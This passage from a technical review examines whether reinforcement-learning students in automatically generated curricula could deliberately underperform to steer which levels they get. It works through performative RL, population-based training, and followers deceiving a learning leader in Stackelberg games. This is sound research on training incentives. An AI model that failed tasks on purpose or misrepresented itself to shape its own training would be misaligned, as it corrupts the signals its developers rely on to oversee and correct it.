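| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
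| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Ordinary training follows the play term, which is positive until q reaches 1, so it pushes the student towards full mastery of the easy level, where the average return is only 0.2. An optimiser that followed the full gradient would stop at q = 0.6, where the return is 0.36. Its student could learn to solve the easy level every time, but would fail 40 per cent of attempts because each failure makes another easy level more likely.

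The ordinary student's training return falls between q = 0.6 and q = 1, even though its skill grows. The incentive to underperform also shrinks as the student's limit on the hard level rises. If that limit is h instead of 0.2, the full optimiser stops at q = (1 + h)/2 and earns a return (1 − h)²/4 higher than at full mastery. This difference is 0.16 when h is 0.2 and 0.01 when h is 0.8.

The curriculum's response still affects the student's return when the update leaves out the curriculum term. *When Better Gets Worse* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) separates the gain from a policy update in the old environment from the gain in the environment that forms in response to the new policy. In the example, raising q from 0.6 to 0.8 would lift the average return from 0.36 to 0.44 under the old mix of levels, but under the new mix the return falls to 0.32. The paper examines 90 cases from two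 small poker games and Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent games, each with a fixed set of candidate updates. In 51 cases, none of the updates ranked best by a low-compute proxy evaluation were among the best after deployment. No teacher chose levels in these games, so the count does not show how often this happens in UED.

### What ordinary training maximises instead

In the example, the play term 1 − q is the derivative of q − q²/2. Ordinary training therefore follows the gradient of that function, which increases until q = 1.

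*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) makes a similar calculation for language models that learn from questions with checkable answers. How an algorithm weights right and wrong answers determines which function of the success probability t it maximises, averaged over the questions. The basic policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, maximises t itself. Training only on correct answers maximises something close to log t, and the popular algorithm GRPO maximises something close to arcsin √t. The choice of function changes how effort is divided between easy and hard questions, but all these functions rise with t.

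The same reasoning applies to a teacher that draws each level in proportion to its learnability, p(1 − p). Ordinary training then climbs the sum over levels of p²/2 − p³/3, because the derivative of each term is p(1 − p). This sum also rises with every level's success rate, even though learnability falls once p passes one half. Under rank-based replay, a level's probability also depends on the other levels' scores, and there may be no single function that training climbs. But a probability is never negative, so the play term never favours a lower return on a level for its own sake.

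For one kind of teacher, the curriculum term vanishes altogether. Suppose the teacher chooses the distribution y over levels that maximises the student's average regret plus a bonus for spreading the choice. The student's objective is to make this maximum as small as possible:

F(w) = max_y [ Σ_θ y(θ) Regret_w(θ) + αH(y) ]

H(y) is the entropy of y, which is larger the more evenly y spreads over the levels, and α sets the size of the bonus. At the teacher's best choice y*, a tiny shift in y leaves the bracket unchanged to first order. The best possible return on a level does not depend on the student, so

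∇F(w) = −Σ_θ y*(θ) ∇U_w(θ)

This is the play term with its sign reversed. A student that improves its play on the levels it is given is already reducing F as fast as it can, so the ordinary update omits nothing. Monette and colleagues proved that their algorithm gets arbitrarily close to a policy where ∇F is zero. The proof requires a fixed set of levels, a teacher that learns much faster than the student, and a score that directly opposes the student's return, such as exact regret. They have no such guarantee for learnability, the score with which their method clearly beat earlier methods in XLand-Minigrid.

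Even when regret is computed exactly, the result holds only for a student whose objective is low regret. A student with a regret of 0.4 on a level gets a return of 0.6 if the best possible return is 1, but 0 if the best possible is 0.4. A process that evaluated students by return could therefore still favour steering towards levels with higher possible returns.

### Stable and optimal policies in a reacting environment

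Performative reinforcement learning studies the same gap in general. It concerns learners whose policy changes the environment they act in, as when a recommender system changes its users' habits. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the framework. Write V(π | π′) for the return of policy π in the environment that forms in response to policy π′. They define two goals:

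- A performatively optimal policy maximises V(π | π). It earns the most once the environment has reacted to it.
- A performatively stable policy π_S maximises V(π | π_S). No other policy would earn more in the environment that π_S has produced, if that environment stayed as it is.

A curriculum fits the framework if drawing a level counts as the first step of each episode. In the example with two levels, the policy with q = 1 is stable because it receives only hard levels, so lowering q would not raise its return unless the teacher reacted. No other q is stable, because the easy level would still come up sometimes and solving it more often would raise the return. The optimal policy, which has q = 0.6, is therefore unstable.

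Mandal and colleagues show that a stable policy can earn less than an unstable one, even with one state and two actions. A policy chooses action a with probability x and action b otherwise. Action a gives a reward of 1/2 − εx and action b gives 1/2 + εx, where ε is a small positive number. A policy that never chooses a is stable and earns 1/2 per step. A policy with x = 1/4 earns 1/2 + ε/8, because choosing a more often raises the reward for b. This policy is not stable, since the learner would earn more by always choosing b if the rewards were frozen.

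Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, split a policy's shortfall from the optimum into a part due to the environment and a part due to play. For a policy π and an optimal policy π_O, the parts are

V(π_O | π_O) − V(π_O | π) and V(π_O | π) − V(π | π)

For the student with q = 1, the whole shortfall of 0.16 is due to the environment, because the student could not score any higher on the levels it receives.

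### Which of the two can training reach?

Most methods for environments that react to the learner's policy aim at stability. In repeated retraining, the learner finds the best policy for the current environment, deploys it, lets the environment react and starts again. Mandal and colleagues proved that this converges to a stable policy if the environment does not react too sharply to changes in the policy and the objective contains a strong enough regularisation term, which penalises extreme policies. They proved a similar result for a learner that takes only one gradient step per round, which is closer to what a UED student does. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, Mandal and Radanović (2024) extended repeated retraining to problems with very many states, provided rewards and transitions are linear in known features. They also bounded the distance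 between stable and optimal policies, which shrinks as the environment reacts less.

Reaching an optimal policy requires information about how the environment reacts to the policy. In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Huang (2025) present an algorithm that makes small random changes to the policy, measures the return of each changed version in the environment that this version produces, and estimates the gradient from the differences. In the example at q = 0.8, the method would compare a return of 0.27 at q = 0.9 with 0.35 at q = 0.7. Dividing the difference by 0.2 gives −0.4, the full gradient in the table. Chen and Huang proved that, if the regularisation is strong relative to the environment's reaction, their algorithm gets as close as desired to an optimal policy in polynomial time. This was the first such result. An outer loop can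 restore the curriculum term in the same way, by comparing whole learners on the results they achieve in their own curricula.

Basu and colleagues prove a theorem that adds the missing terms to the ordinary policy gradient, accounting for how the policy shifts the environment's rewards and transitions. For a curriculum, the transition term would correspond to ∇ log Λ_w(θ). Their algorithm converges to within a certain distance of an optimal policy, and the remaining error disappears if the environment stops reacting to the policy. In a grid world, over 20 runs of 1,000 iterations each, it reached an average return of about 18, while the retraining method of Mandal and colleagues stayed near 0. The grid world was the only benchmark available for such methods.

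Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, studies what stability is possible when the environment may react abruptly to the learner's policy. The learner may mix policies by drawing one at random for each episode. Mandal proved that a simple update rule always leads to a locally stable mixture, which no small change would improve, to first order, if the environments stayed as they are. A globally stable mixture, which no other single policy would outperform in those same environments, does not always exist. Under both definitions, the alternative policy "does not receive its own performative effect", meaning the environments do not react to it, so a stable learner may still have much to gain from steering.

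### Where the analogy with a curriculum fails

Many of these proofs assume that a small change in the policy causes only a small change in the environment. Prioritized level replay breaks this assumption, since under its original temperature setting one swap at the top of the ranking can move almost all replays from one level to another. Mandal's result on local stability survives such jumps. The result on global stability does not help much, because it guarantees a gap no larger than a floor of

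γε_P / (1 − γ)³

where ε_P measures how far the transition probabilities can move from a fixed reference. A teacher that can put nearly all its weight on either of two levels makes ε_P about 1. With γ = 0.99 the floor is then 990,000, in a setting where no return can exceed 100.

In the basic framework, the environment depends only on the current policy. A curriculum can also depend on its history, because a replay buffer holds scores from earlier versions of the student and ACCEL builds new levels by editing old ones. Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, let each new environment depend on the previous one as well as on the policy. They prove convergence to a stable policy for several forms of retraining, including one that combines data from several rounds. They assume that if the learner keeps the same policy,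 the environment settles into a state that does not depend on where it began. A curriculum may not satisfy this assumption, since a buffer may drop a level that a random generator never produces again.

When the teacher has memory, a harmful update can raise the student's return for a while. Suppose the teacher in the example gives the hard level with probability m, and m moves a tenth of the way towards q each round. A student that jumps from q = 0.6 to q = 1 at first earns 0.52, because 40 per cent of its levels are still easy. After seven rounds its return is below the old 0.36, and it keeps falling towards 0.2. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in Leduc poker. Of the updates that looked like improvements beforehand, 2.5 per cent made things worse when the opponents adapted for one step, and 51.7 per cent did when they adapted for eight.

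Research on performative reinforcement learning studies which policy a learner should deploy, and usually treats every policy as available. In UED, past levels also help determine which skills the student has, and hence which policies it can reach. The example leaves out this effect by fixing the limit on the hard level at 20 per cent. If practice could raise that limit, a student that avoided hard levels would give up later returns for present ones.

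UED also differs from a recommender system in its purpose. A recommender system earns its return in the environment it has changed, so its owner wants a performatively optimal policy. A UED curriculum is a means to good performance on other levels. Suppose a test contains the easy and the hard level in equal numbers. The stable student with q = 1 solves 60 per cent of it, while the optimal student with q = 0.6 solves 40 per cent. Adding the curriculum term to the student's gradient would raise the training return but worsen the performance the developer cares about. Omitting the term works as a safeguard here, although the omission comes from the ordinary way of computing gradients and not from deliberate design.

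### Influence that no reward favours

Leaving out the curriculum term removes a systematic incentive to steer, but the curriculum still depends on what the student does. A student may forget an old skill while learning a new one, or fail because it is exploring. Training on one level can also make the student worse at another, since the same network plays both. Each of these accidents changes the student's results, which affect the levels it gets next.

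If a student forgets a level under exact regret, the level's score rises, the teacher brings it back and ordinary training restores the skill. Under learnability, a lasting failure can go uncorrected. The play term multiplies the push to improve on a level by the probability of drawing that level, so a level that is never drawn provides no push. If the teacher draws levels in proportion to learnability, a level the student solves 1 per cent of the time gets about 25 times less practice than one it solves half the time. A habit of failing the first level can last because the student rarely trains on that level, even though training never rewarded the habit.

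A student can fail certain levels and then get fewer of them even if the failures serve no objective and the student neither represents the teacher nor plans ahead. This may look like steering. A record of scores and levels would show the student's influence on the curriculum, but that record alone would not show whether the student failed because failing changed which levels came next.

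## When could training select for steering anyway?

An outer loop can credit the student for steering even when the student's own update does not. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed this with learners whose training gave them no reason to invest in a better future environment. These learners almost never did so on their own, but many did when an outer loop selected among them, even though the reward function had not changed.

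### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's inputs caused by the learner's own behaviour. In the paper's main example, a developer scores a news recommender by how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by predicting better, or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. Such shifts can also be welcome, as when a collision alarm helps drivers avoid the crashes it predicts. A student that influences its curriculum causes the same kind of shift.

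Krueger and colleagues distinguish three things that the word "incentive" often runs together:

- An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance.
- It is revealed to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is hidden.
- A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. It may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because of limited capacity, too little data or bad luck.

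In the earlier example with an easy and a hard level, failing 40 per cent of the easy levels raises the average return from 0.20 to 0.36, so the learner has an incentive to fail them. The ordinary policy gradient hides this incentive, but a developer who changes the learning algorithm can reveal it without changing the reward.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

In the reinforcement learning test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action, which it cannot observe. It cooperates or defects in each round, and its reward is as follows.

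| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current round's reward by 1/2 and raises the next round's by 1, so it benefits any learner that gives the next reward more than half the weight of the present one. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per round, while one that always defects earns −1/2. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0, which gives the next reward no weight. The intended behaviour is therefore to defect, and an agent fails the test if it mostly cooperates.

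The agent has a single parameter, which REINFORCE adjusts and a fixed function converts into a probability of defecting. It has no memory or model of its environment and cannot plan, so if it learns to cooperate, the cause must be how training selects that parameter.

In a companion test with supervised learning, the learner predicts two random numbers, both with mean 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. However, if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 in the next round. This false prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the first number's variance from the next round's error.

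Without an outer loop, the learners trained by gradient descent and REINFORCE passed, almost without exception.

### What population-based training changed

*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for adjusting settings such as the learning rate during training. Many learners train in parallel. The algorithm periodically evaluates them, overwrites a weak learner with the weights and settings of a stronger one, and randomly alters the copied settings. The evaluation may use a different measure from the one that drives the weight updates. Krueger and colleagues replaced the weakest 20 per cent of learners with copies of the strongest 20 per cent, judging each by its reward in the last round before each evaluation.

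With this outer loop, agents often failed both tests when the population was large and the interval short. A population of 1,000 is more likely than one of 10 to contain an unusual learner that happens to cooperate, and short intervals give the algorithm more chances to copy it.

Krueger and colleagues propose two causes, one of which is a longer horizon. Over several rounds, a learner's final reward depends partly on its earlier actions, so selection favours learners that left themselves in a good position. To isolate this cause, they replaced population-based training with a second REINFORCE loop that maximised the sum of rewards over the last T rounds. Cooperation then appeared only when T was greater than 1.

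But population-based training also produced cooperation at T = 1, where the evaluation covers a single round. The proposed explanation is that a learner's present policy correlates with its present state. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it receives the benefit of that earlier cooperation now, and its reward is high despite its current action.

Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate until one switches to defecting. After each round, the algorithm replaces the lowest-reward policy with a copy of the highest-reward one. They describe the first two rounds, and the table follows the same rules until no defectors remain.

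| Round | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3 to 5 | Copy after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | 1 to 2 |
| 2 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | 2 to 1 (no change) |
| 3 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | 3 to 1 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | 3 to 1 (no change) |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | 3 to 2 |

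Learners 1 and 2 each gain once from defecting, because their previous policies had cooperated. After that, their own earlier defections lower their rewards, and copies of cooperators replace them. The example leaves out REINFORCE, which in the real test keeps pushing every learner towards defection. The result there depends on whether copying spreads cooperation faster than REINFORCE pushes learners to defect.

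### Cooperation without an outer loop

Q-learning can fail the test by itself. The algorithm estimates each action's average reward and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. Krueger and colleagues again set γ to 0 and had the agent act at random a tenth of the time. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating in 80 to 90 per cent of rounds. In a larger set, 10 of 30 runs failed, and the cooperation persisted in runs of 50,000 rounds. The failing agents had begun as if they had just cooperated, with one artificial memory of defecting twice in a row. Without this start, every agent learned to defect.

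Correlation can explain the failures. Let m be the probability that the agent's present action matches its previous one, whichever action it takes. Its average rewards are then

Defecting: 1/2 − m

Cooperating: m − 1

If the previous action were equally likely to be cooperating or defecting, m would be 1/2 and defecting would look better, at 0 versus −1/2 for cooperating. Cooperating looks better once m exceeds 3/4.

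The agent does not settle there, because m differs between the two actions. While it mostly cooperates, its rare defections follow cooperation and earn 1/2, so its estimate for defecting rises slowly until it switches. Repeated defections then earn −1/2 each, which quickly lowers that estimate. The agent hardly ever cooperates during this run, so its estimate for cooperating stays high, and it soon switches back.

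Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, analysed the same kind of cycle between two Q-learners that play each other, out of concern that pricing algorithms might collude. They proved that when both learners start with the same estimates and learn in very small steps, cooperation can persist if the exploration rate ε is below

1 − √((2 − g)/g)

where g, between 1 and 2, measures how attractive joint cooperation is. Above the threshold, both learners end up defecting. Below it, the starting estimates decide the outcome, which fits the special start that the 2020 experiment needed.

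The result also allows a numerical check that neither paper makes. Two identical learners face the same average rewards as one learner facing its recent self, and the rewards in the 2020 test correspond to g = 4/3. The threshold is then about 0.29, well above the 0.1 that Krueger and colleagues used. The equations predict cooperation in 89 per cent of rounds, with both estimates near −0.05. The failing agents cooperated in 80 to 90 per cent of rounds, with both estimates around −0.07. This is good evidence for the correlation explanation, at least in Q-learning. Banchio and Mantegazza also found that the cycles vanish if the algorithm updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed, which suggests that the neglected estimate causes them.

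Theory also limits how stable such cooperation can be. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied learners whose rewards depend directly on their policy as well as their actions. They proved that a learner which values individual actions, and whose exploration fades over time, can converge only to a policy whose every action is optimal given the environment's response to that policy. In the 2020 game, defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating under any fixed policy, so a Q-learner can keep returning to cooperation but cannot converge to it.

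A learner that assigned values to whole policies would not face this obstacle, because always cooperating earns more than always defecting. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites the theorem as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. That change would reveal the incentive in settings where the developer wants it to stay hidden.

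### Context swapping and where it failed

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy, which trains N learners in N copies of the environment and moves every learner to the next copy after each round. A learner that cooperates then helps the next learner to arrive in that copy. Population-based training compares rewards to decide which learners to copy, so raising a rival's reward makes the cooperating learner less likely to be copied.

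Swapping brought cooperation close to its level without an outer loop in both tests. The main exception was a population of 10 evaluated after every round, which still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. Swapping also kept every Q-learning run from settling into mostly cooperative play.

It did not work in a simulation of news recommendation. In the simulation, showing a reader an article increases that type of reader's interest in similar articles, and readers who like what they see use the service more. Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommenders with and without population-based training, which selected among them by accuracy every 10 steps, and repeated the experiment 20 times. Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests drift faster and further and the mix of readers change faster.

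Some shift was inevitable in this simulation, so it makes sense to compare recommenders of equal accuracy. Those trained with population-based training caused less shift than the others below about 60 per cent accuracy, and more above it. Context swapping did not significantly change the shift under population-based training, and mainly hampered learning when used without it. Krueger and colleagues think context swapping is unsuitable here because the copies of the environment diverge, so the best behaviour in one may not be the best in the next.

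### Three ways a curriculum could restore the credit

None of these experiments included a UED teacher, so applying their results to curricula is an inference. A teacher's buffer or generator retains information about the student's past results, much as the state in the prisoner's dilemma records the last action. Deliberate underperformance corresponds to cooperation, since it lowers return now and may bring levels with higher returns later. Three features of a training design could cause training to select for that trade.

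The most direct way for training to select for steering is to select students by their return on their own curricula. Jaderberg and colleagues evaluated reinforcement learning agents by mean return per episode, which is a fair comparison when all agents face the same tasks. But under UED, each student's return comes from levels that its own results helped to choose.

In the earlier example, one student always solves the easy level and another fails it 40 per cent of the time. If the outer loop compares their returns over 100 episodes each, it will select the second about 99 times in 100, although the first does better when both take the same test. If a developer added ordinary population-based training to such a system, it would copy the worse student.

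The timing of the comparison also matters, because population-based training selects for current performance. With the slow-moving teacher described earlier, a student that fully masters its curriculum performs better for several rounds before the harder curriculum arrives. Selection would therefore favour mastery during those rounds and underperformance afterwards. If the algorithm copies only weights, the copy also starts with a curriculum produced by another student's results, like learner 2 in the table.

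Training could also select for steering if the return continued across levels, so that the update for an action on one level included rewards from the next. Even a student with no memory of earlier levels could then learn a fixed habit of failing certain levels. Memory that persists across levels would let the student notice how the teacher reacts and adapt to it, but training would not reward this adaptation unless the return also continued.

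Discounting weakens this route when levels are long. With γ = 0.99, a reward 75 steps away keeps 47 per cent of its weight, and one 300 steps away keeps 5 per cent.

The last route is meta-learning over whole training runs, where an outer loop adjusts starting weights, update rules or settings according to how each run turns out. A run's result reflects everything the teacher did in response to the student, so this route gives credit for steering over the longest horizon of the three. But the control is coarser. Krueger and colleagues point out that population-based training changes the weights directly, many times within a run, while most methods for tuning settings can influence them only indirectly.

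The outer loop favours different kinds of steering depending on what it measures. If it measures return on the student's own curriculum, it favours steering towards easy or high-reward levels. Measuring performance on a fixed set of held-out levels removes that incentive, but not every reason to steer. If a student's failures during training happened to bring it more instructive practice, it would do better on the held-out levels, and selection would favour those failures as long as the student did not also fail on the held-out levels.

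The tests provide little evidence about how often any of this would happen. Krueger and colleagues made their environments extremely simple so that a learner would pursue any incentive revealed to it, and selection had to find only one number. In a large network, a tendency to fail the right levels would first have to arise by chance and then survive the inner loop, which constantly trains the network to succeed.

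### What selected the agents in XLand and AdA?

Two large DeepMind systems combined automatic curricula with some of these features. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Open-Ended Learning Team, 2021) trained agents in XLand, a simulated 3D world where a task consists of a landscape, a goal for each player and a set of co-players. Before an agent trains on a proposed task, the system runs both the agent and a random player on it ten times. It accepts the task only if the agent rarely scores high but reliably beats the random player, and the random player scores low.

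An agent can therefore lose a task by mastering it or by playing no better than chance. In one example setting from the paper, a single score above 450, on a scale of 0 to 900, excludes a task. An agent could keep a task it had mastered by holding its scores below 450, but the weight updates don't favour this because they maximise the expected return on the current distribution of tasks.

XLand also had an outer loop of the kind that failed the 2020 tests. Each agent in a population trained on its own distribution of tasks, and population-based training adjusted the acceptance thresholds. When one agent replaced another, the system copied the replacement's weights, thresholds and current task distribution. Steering that helped an agent in the comparison that decided replacements could have spread along with the curriculum it produced.

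The team compared agents on a validation set, though, rather than on the agents' own curricula. The set contained 2,900 combinations of landscape and game that the system kept out of training, so an agent would have gained nothing by arranging easy training tasks for itself. The team divided each agent's score on a task by an estimate of the best obtainable score, then compared agents at every percentile from the lowest score to the median. One agent replaced another only if it was at least as good at every percentile and better at one or more.

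Selection could still have favoured agents that influenced their curriculum in ways that gave them better practice, and the acceptance thresholds were deliberately tuned for that purpose. An agent that underperformed to keep useful tasks would have needed to do so in training but not in validation. The system generated both sets of tasks in a similar way, so the agent would have found them hard to tell apart.

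*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) presents AdA, an agent that learns an unfamiliar task by attempting it several times. Each episode contains up to six trials of the same task. The task resets between trials, but AdA's memory and the discounted return continue across them. Training can therefore reward exploration in an early trial that leads to success in a later one. AdA's memory resets when the episode ends, so it doesn't carry over from one task to another.

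AdA's teacher chooses tasks only between episodes. It uses a version of prioritized level replay that scores a task by the value function's errors in the last trial, since errors in earlier trials may only reflect exploration. AdA observes how many trials remain, so it has the information to behave differently in the last one, but its training gives it no credit for the effect on later tasks. That would change if the teacher could choose a new task for each trial within an episode, because AdA's memory and return would then both span the teacher's decisions.

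AdA did not use population-based training, so it had no population of students that an outer loop could compare by the curricula they had brought about. At first it learned partly by imitating one smaller agent, which the team had trained in the same way.

One part of AdA's training resembles the 2020 test quite closely. In the two-player version, the system saved a copy of the agent every 500 million frames and added it to the pool of co-players, so the agent later played with earlier copies of itself. An agent that became more cooperative would eventually have met more cooperative partners. But a training episode had at most six trials of at most 40 seconds each, so the benefit would have come long after the episode ended, too late to count toward its return.

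## What could a student that plans ahead gain?

A student that could predict the teacher's reactions might accept a bad result now to get better levels later. Whether it would gain from this depends on its reward and on how the teacher scores levels. Economists and computer scientists studied similar problems long before UED, mostly with people or firms in the student's place.

### Environment design with an agent that thinks ahead

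The term "environment design" is older than UED. Haoqi Zhang and David Parkes used it for problems in which someone wants an agent to behave a certain way and can change its surroundings but cannot give it orders. In *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (2008), they studied a designer who can attach limited extra rewards to some situations but does not know what the agent already wants.

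Their designer starts with a guess at the agent's preferences that fits its behaviour so far, then offers an incentive that would improve the behaviour if the guess were right. If the agent does something unexpected, the guess was wrong, and the new behaviour rules out other guesses too. The process ends when no remaining guess allows a further improvement. In a simulation, parents used incentives to get a child to come home from school instead of staying in the park. With the best way of choosing guesses, the process took fewer than seven rounds on average.

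This inference works only if the agent does what is best for it under the current incentives and ignores how its choice affects later ones. A child who understood the procedure could linger in the park to seem harder to persuade, and so get bigger treats. Zhang and Parkes left such strategic agents aside. In a companion paper, *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation* (2008), they remarked that a forward-looking agent might misrepresent its preferences. They added that a simple rule could still teach it the desired behaviour, provided the agent was patient enough and the available incentives were large enough to produce that behaviour.

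In *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent* (2009), Zhang, Chen and Parkes added two conditions. The designer cares only about whether the agent adopts one target behaviour, and the agent would rather have any of the designer's possible changes to the environment than none. The agent may still try to influence which changes it gets, but if it makes the designer give up, the changes stop. A sufficiently patient agent therefore ends up doing what the designer wants. For this result they cite their *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* (2009), where they used game theory to extend the incentive method to strategic agents.

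Patience can lead the agent to comply. Suppose the agent has misled the designer, and the designer's last possible offer makes the target behaviour worth 2 per round to the agent and some other behaviour worth 4. If the agent picks the other behaviour, it earns 4 once, then the designer gives up and the agent earns 0 from then on. Let δ be the weight the agent gives the next round relative to the present one. Complying in every round is worth 2/(1 − δ), which is at least 4 when δ is at least 1/2. An agent with a lower δ takes the 4 and loses the incentives.

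A UED teacher does not meet these conditions. It has no single target behaviour, and it keeps supplying levels however often the student fails, so the student does not face the threat that makes the patient agent comply.

### Followers who mislead a learning leader

A Stackelberg game has two players who move in order. The leader commits to a strategy, which may be a set of probabilities over its actions, and the follower observes the strategy and responds. If BR(x) is the set of the follower's best responses to strategy x, and u_L is the leader's payoff, the leader solves

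max u_L(x, j) over all x and all j in BR(x)

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes UED as a leader-follower game, with the teacher as leader and the student as follower. By convention, a follower in such a game that has several equally good responses picks the one the leader prefers.

A leader who does not know the follower's payoffs can try to learn them from its responses. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) shows how a follower can exploit this. In its example, a ranger patrols one of two areas and a poacher raids one. A poacher who meets the patrol gets −1. When prices are high, a successful raid is worth 3 in area 1 and 1/3 in area 2. When prices are normal, it is worth 1 in either area. The ranger considers the two cases equally likely, and only the poacher knows which is true.

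The ranger's best strategy against a high-price poacher is to patrol area 1 three quarters of the time, which leaves the poacher with an average payoff of 0. Its best strategy against a normal-price poacher is to patrol each area half the time. To find out which type it faces, the ranger could patrol area 1 for 60 per cent of the time and watch which area the poacher raids. A high-price poacher would do best to raid area 1, for an average payoff of 0.6, and a normal-price poacher would raid area 2.

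If the high-price poacher raids area 2 as well, it averages −0.2 per round during the test, giving up 0.8 per round. But the ranger then switches to equal patrols, so in every later round the poacher can raid area 1 for an average of 1 instead of 0. A student that deliberately underperforms under a curriculum would likewise give up reward early to gain more later. Gan and colleagues mention a closer case, in which people taking large-scale exams hide their ability in the hope of getting a test they prefer.

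The ranger can defend itself with little loss of payoff by patrolling area 1 very slightly more than half the time, which makes a normal-price poacher prefer area 2. A high-price poacher imitating a normal-price one must then raid area 2 too, where it averages −1/3, so it does better by being honest. The ranger averages 0.2475, compared with 0 if the deception works. In general, though, Gan and colleagues proved that even approximating the best defence is computationally intractable unless P = NP. The problem becomes tractable if the leader may randomise among strategies for each type of follower and requires that honesty be every follower's best choice.

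In that model the follower can imitate only a limited set of types. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, let it act as if it had any payoffs at all. They proved that it can then bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least

M = max_x min_j u_L(x, j)

which is the most the leader can guarantee itself against a hostile follower. The follower cooperates with one strategy of the leader's and responds to all others in ways that hurt the leader, so that the leader learns to choose the one the follower wants.

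In one of their examples, the leader gets 1 if both players choose their first action, and 0 otherwise. The follower's first action gives the follower 1 if the leader chooses its second action and 0 if not, while the follower's second action always gives it, say, 0.1. An honest follower gets 0.1, because the leader plays its own first action 90 per cent of the time, the most it can without making the follower switch to its second action. If the follower acts as if its second action gave it 1, the leader has nothing to gain from its own first action and may abandon it. The follower then gets 1, and the leader's payoff falls from 0.9 to 0. The false payoffs leave this leader indifferent between its actions, but Birmpas and colleagues showed that a follower can avoid such ties for an arbitrarily small loss.

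In both models, the leader can work out an optimal commitment from what it has learned about the follower. Yu and Chen (2024), in *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games*, studied a leader that learns only from its own rewards, repeating actions that have earned high rewards. Such a leader is closer to a trained level generator. Their example has the following payoffs, with the leader's first in each cell.

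| | Follower plays b₁ | Follower plays b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a₁ | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.05 |
| Leader plays a₂ | 0.2, 1 | 0.3, 0.1 |

A follower that always chooses its best response plays b₁. The leader then learns to play a₁, and the follower gets 0.1. If the follower answers a₁ with b₂ instead, the leader gets only 0.1 from a₁ and 0.2 from a₂, so it settles on a₂ and the follower gets 1. The deception lowers the follower's payoff by 0.05 each time the leader tries a₁, which happens less and less often.

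### How much does the follower need to know?

In the models of Gan and colleagues and of Birmpas and colleagues, the follower knows both players' payoffs, while the leader knows only its own. In *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023) studied a follower that starts out knowing nothing about the leader's payoffs. It reports invented payoffs for itself and learns whether they would lead to a given outcome. Chen and colleagues proved that the follower can find the lie that gives it the highest payoff, using a number of these queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Their proof assumes that the leader treats each report as coming from a new follower, as an online shop might if one customer opened many accounts.

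| Work | What the follower knows | What the leader learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Gan and colleagues | Both players' payoffs, the possible types and the leader's plan for each | Behaviour that fits one of the possible types |
| Birmpas and colleagues | Both players' payoffs | The follower's responses or apparent payoffs |
| Chen and colleagues | Its own payoffs, and yes-or-no answers about the leader's choices | Reported payoffs, each treated as new |
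| Yu and Chen | Both players' rewards, exactly or with noise | Its own rewards, round by round |

Yu and Chen also considered a follower that sees only its own rewards. They concluded that it cannot manipulate the leader and should choose its best response each time. Work by Chen and colleagues suggests that this conclusion does not always hold, because a leader's choices can reveal what the follower needs to know about the leader's payoffs.

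A UED student normally sees neither the teacher's scores nor the formula behind them. With memory that lasted across levels, it could still learn by experiment which levels tend to follow which results. Prioritized level replay would make this easier in one respect, because it replaces a level's score after each new episode, so an old experiment has little lasting effect on the scores. But experiments also change the student. A follower in these games can try a response and drop it, whereas ordinary training adjusts the student's network after every batch of episodes and makes the actions that led to failure less probable.

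Deception can sometimes help the leader. Gan and colleagues give a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which both players get −2 without deception. If the follower pretends to value mutual cooperation, the leader can safely commit to cooperating, and both get −1. In an example from *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026), a follower that knows the leader's learning rule reduces the leader's losses because its manipulation partly corrects a bias in the leader's estimates. By the same logic, a student could in principle improve a curriculum by steering it, if the teacher's scores were poor enough and the student's interests happened to match the teacher's goal.

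### Patience and the ratchet effect

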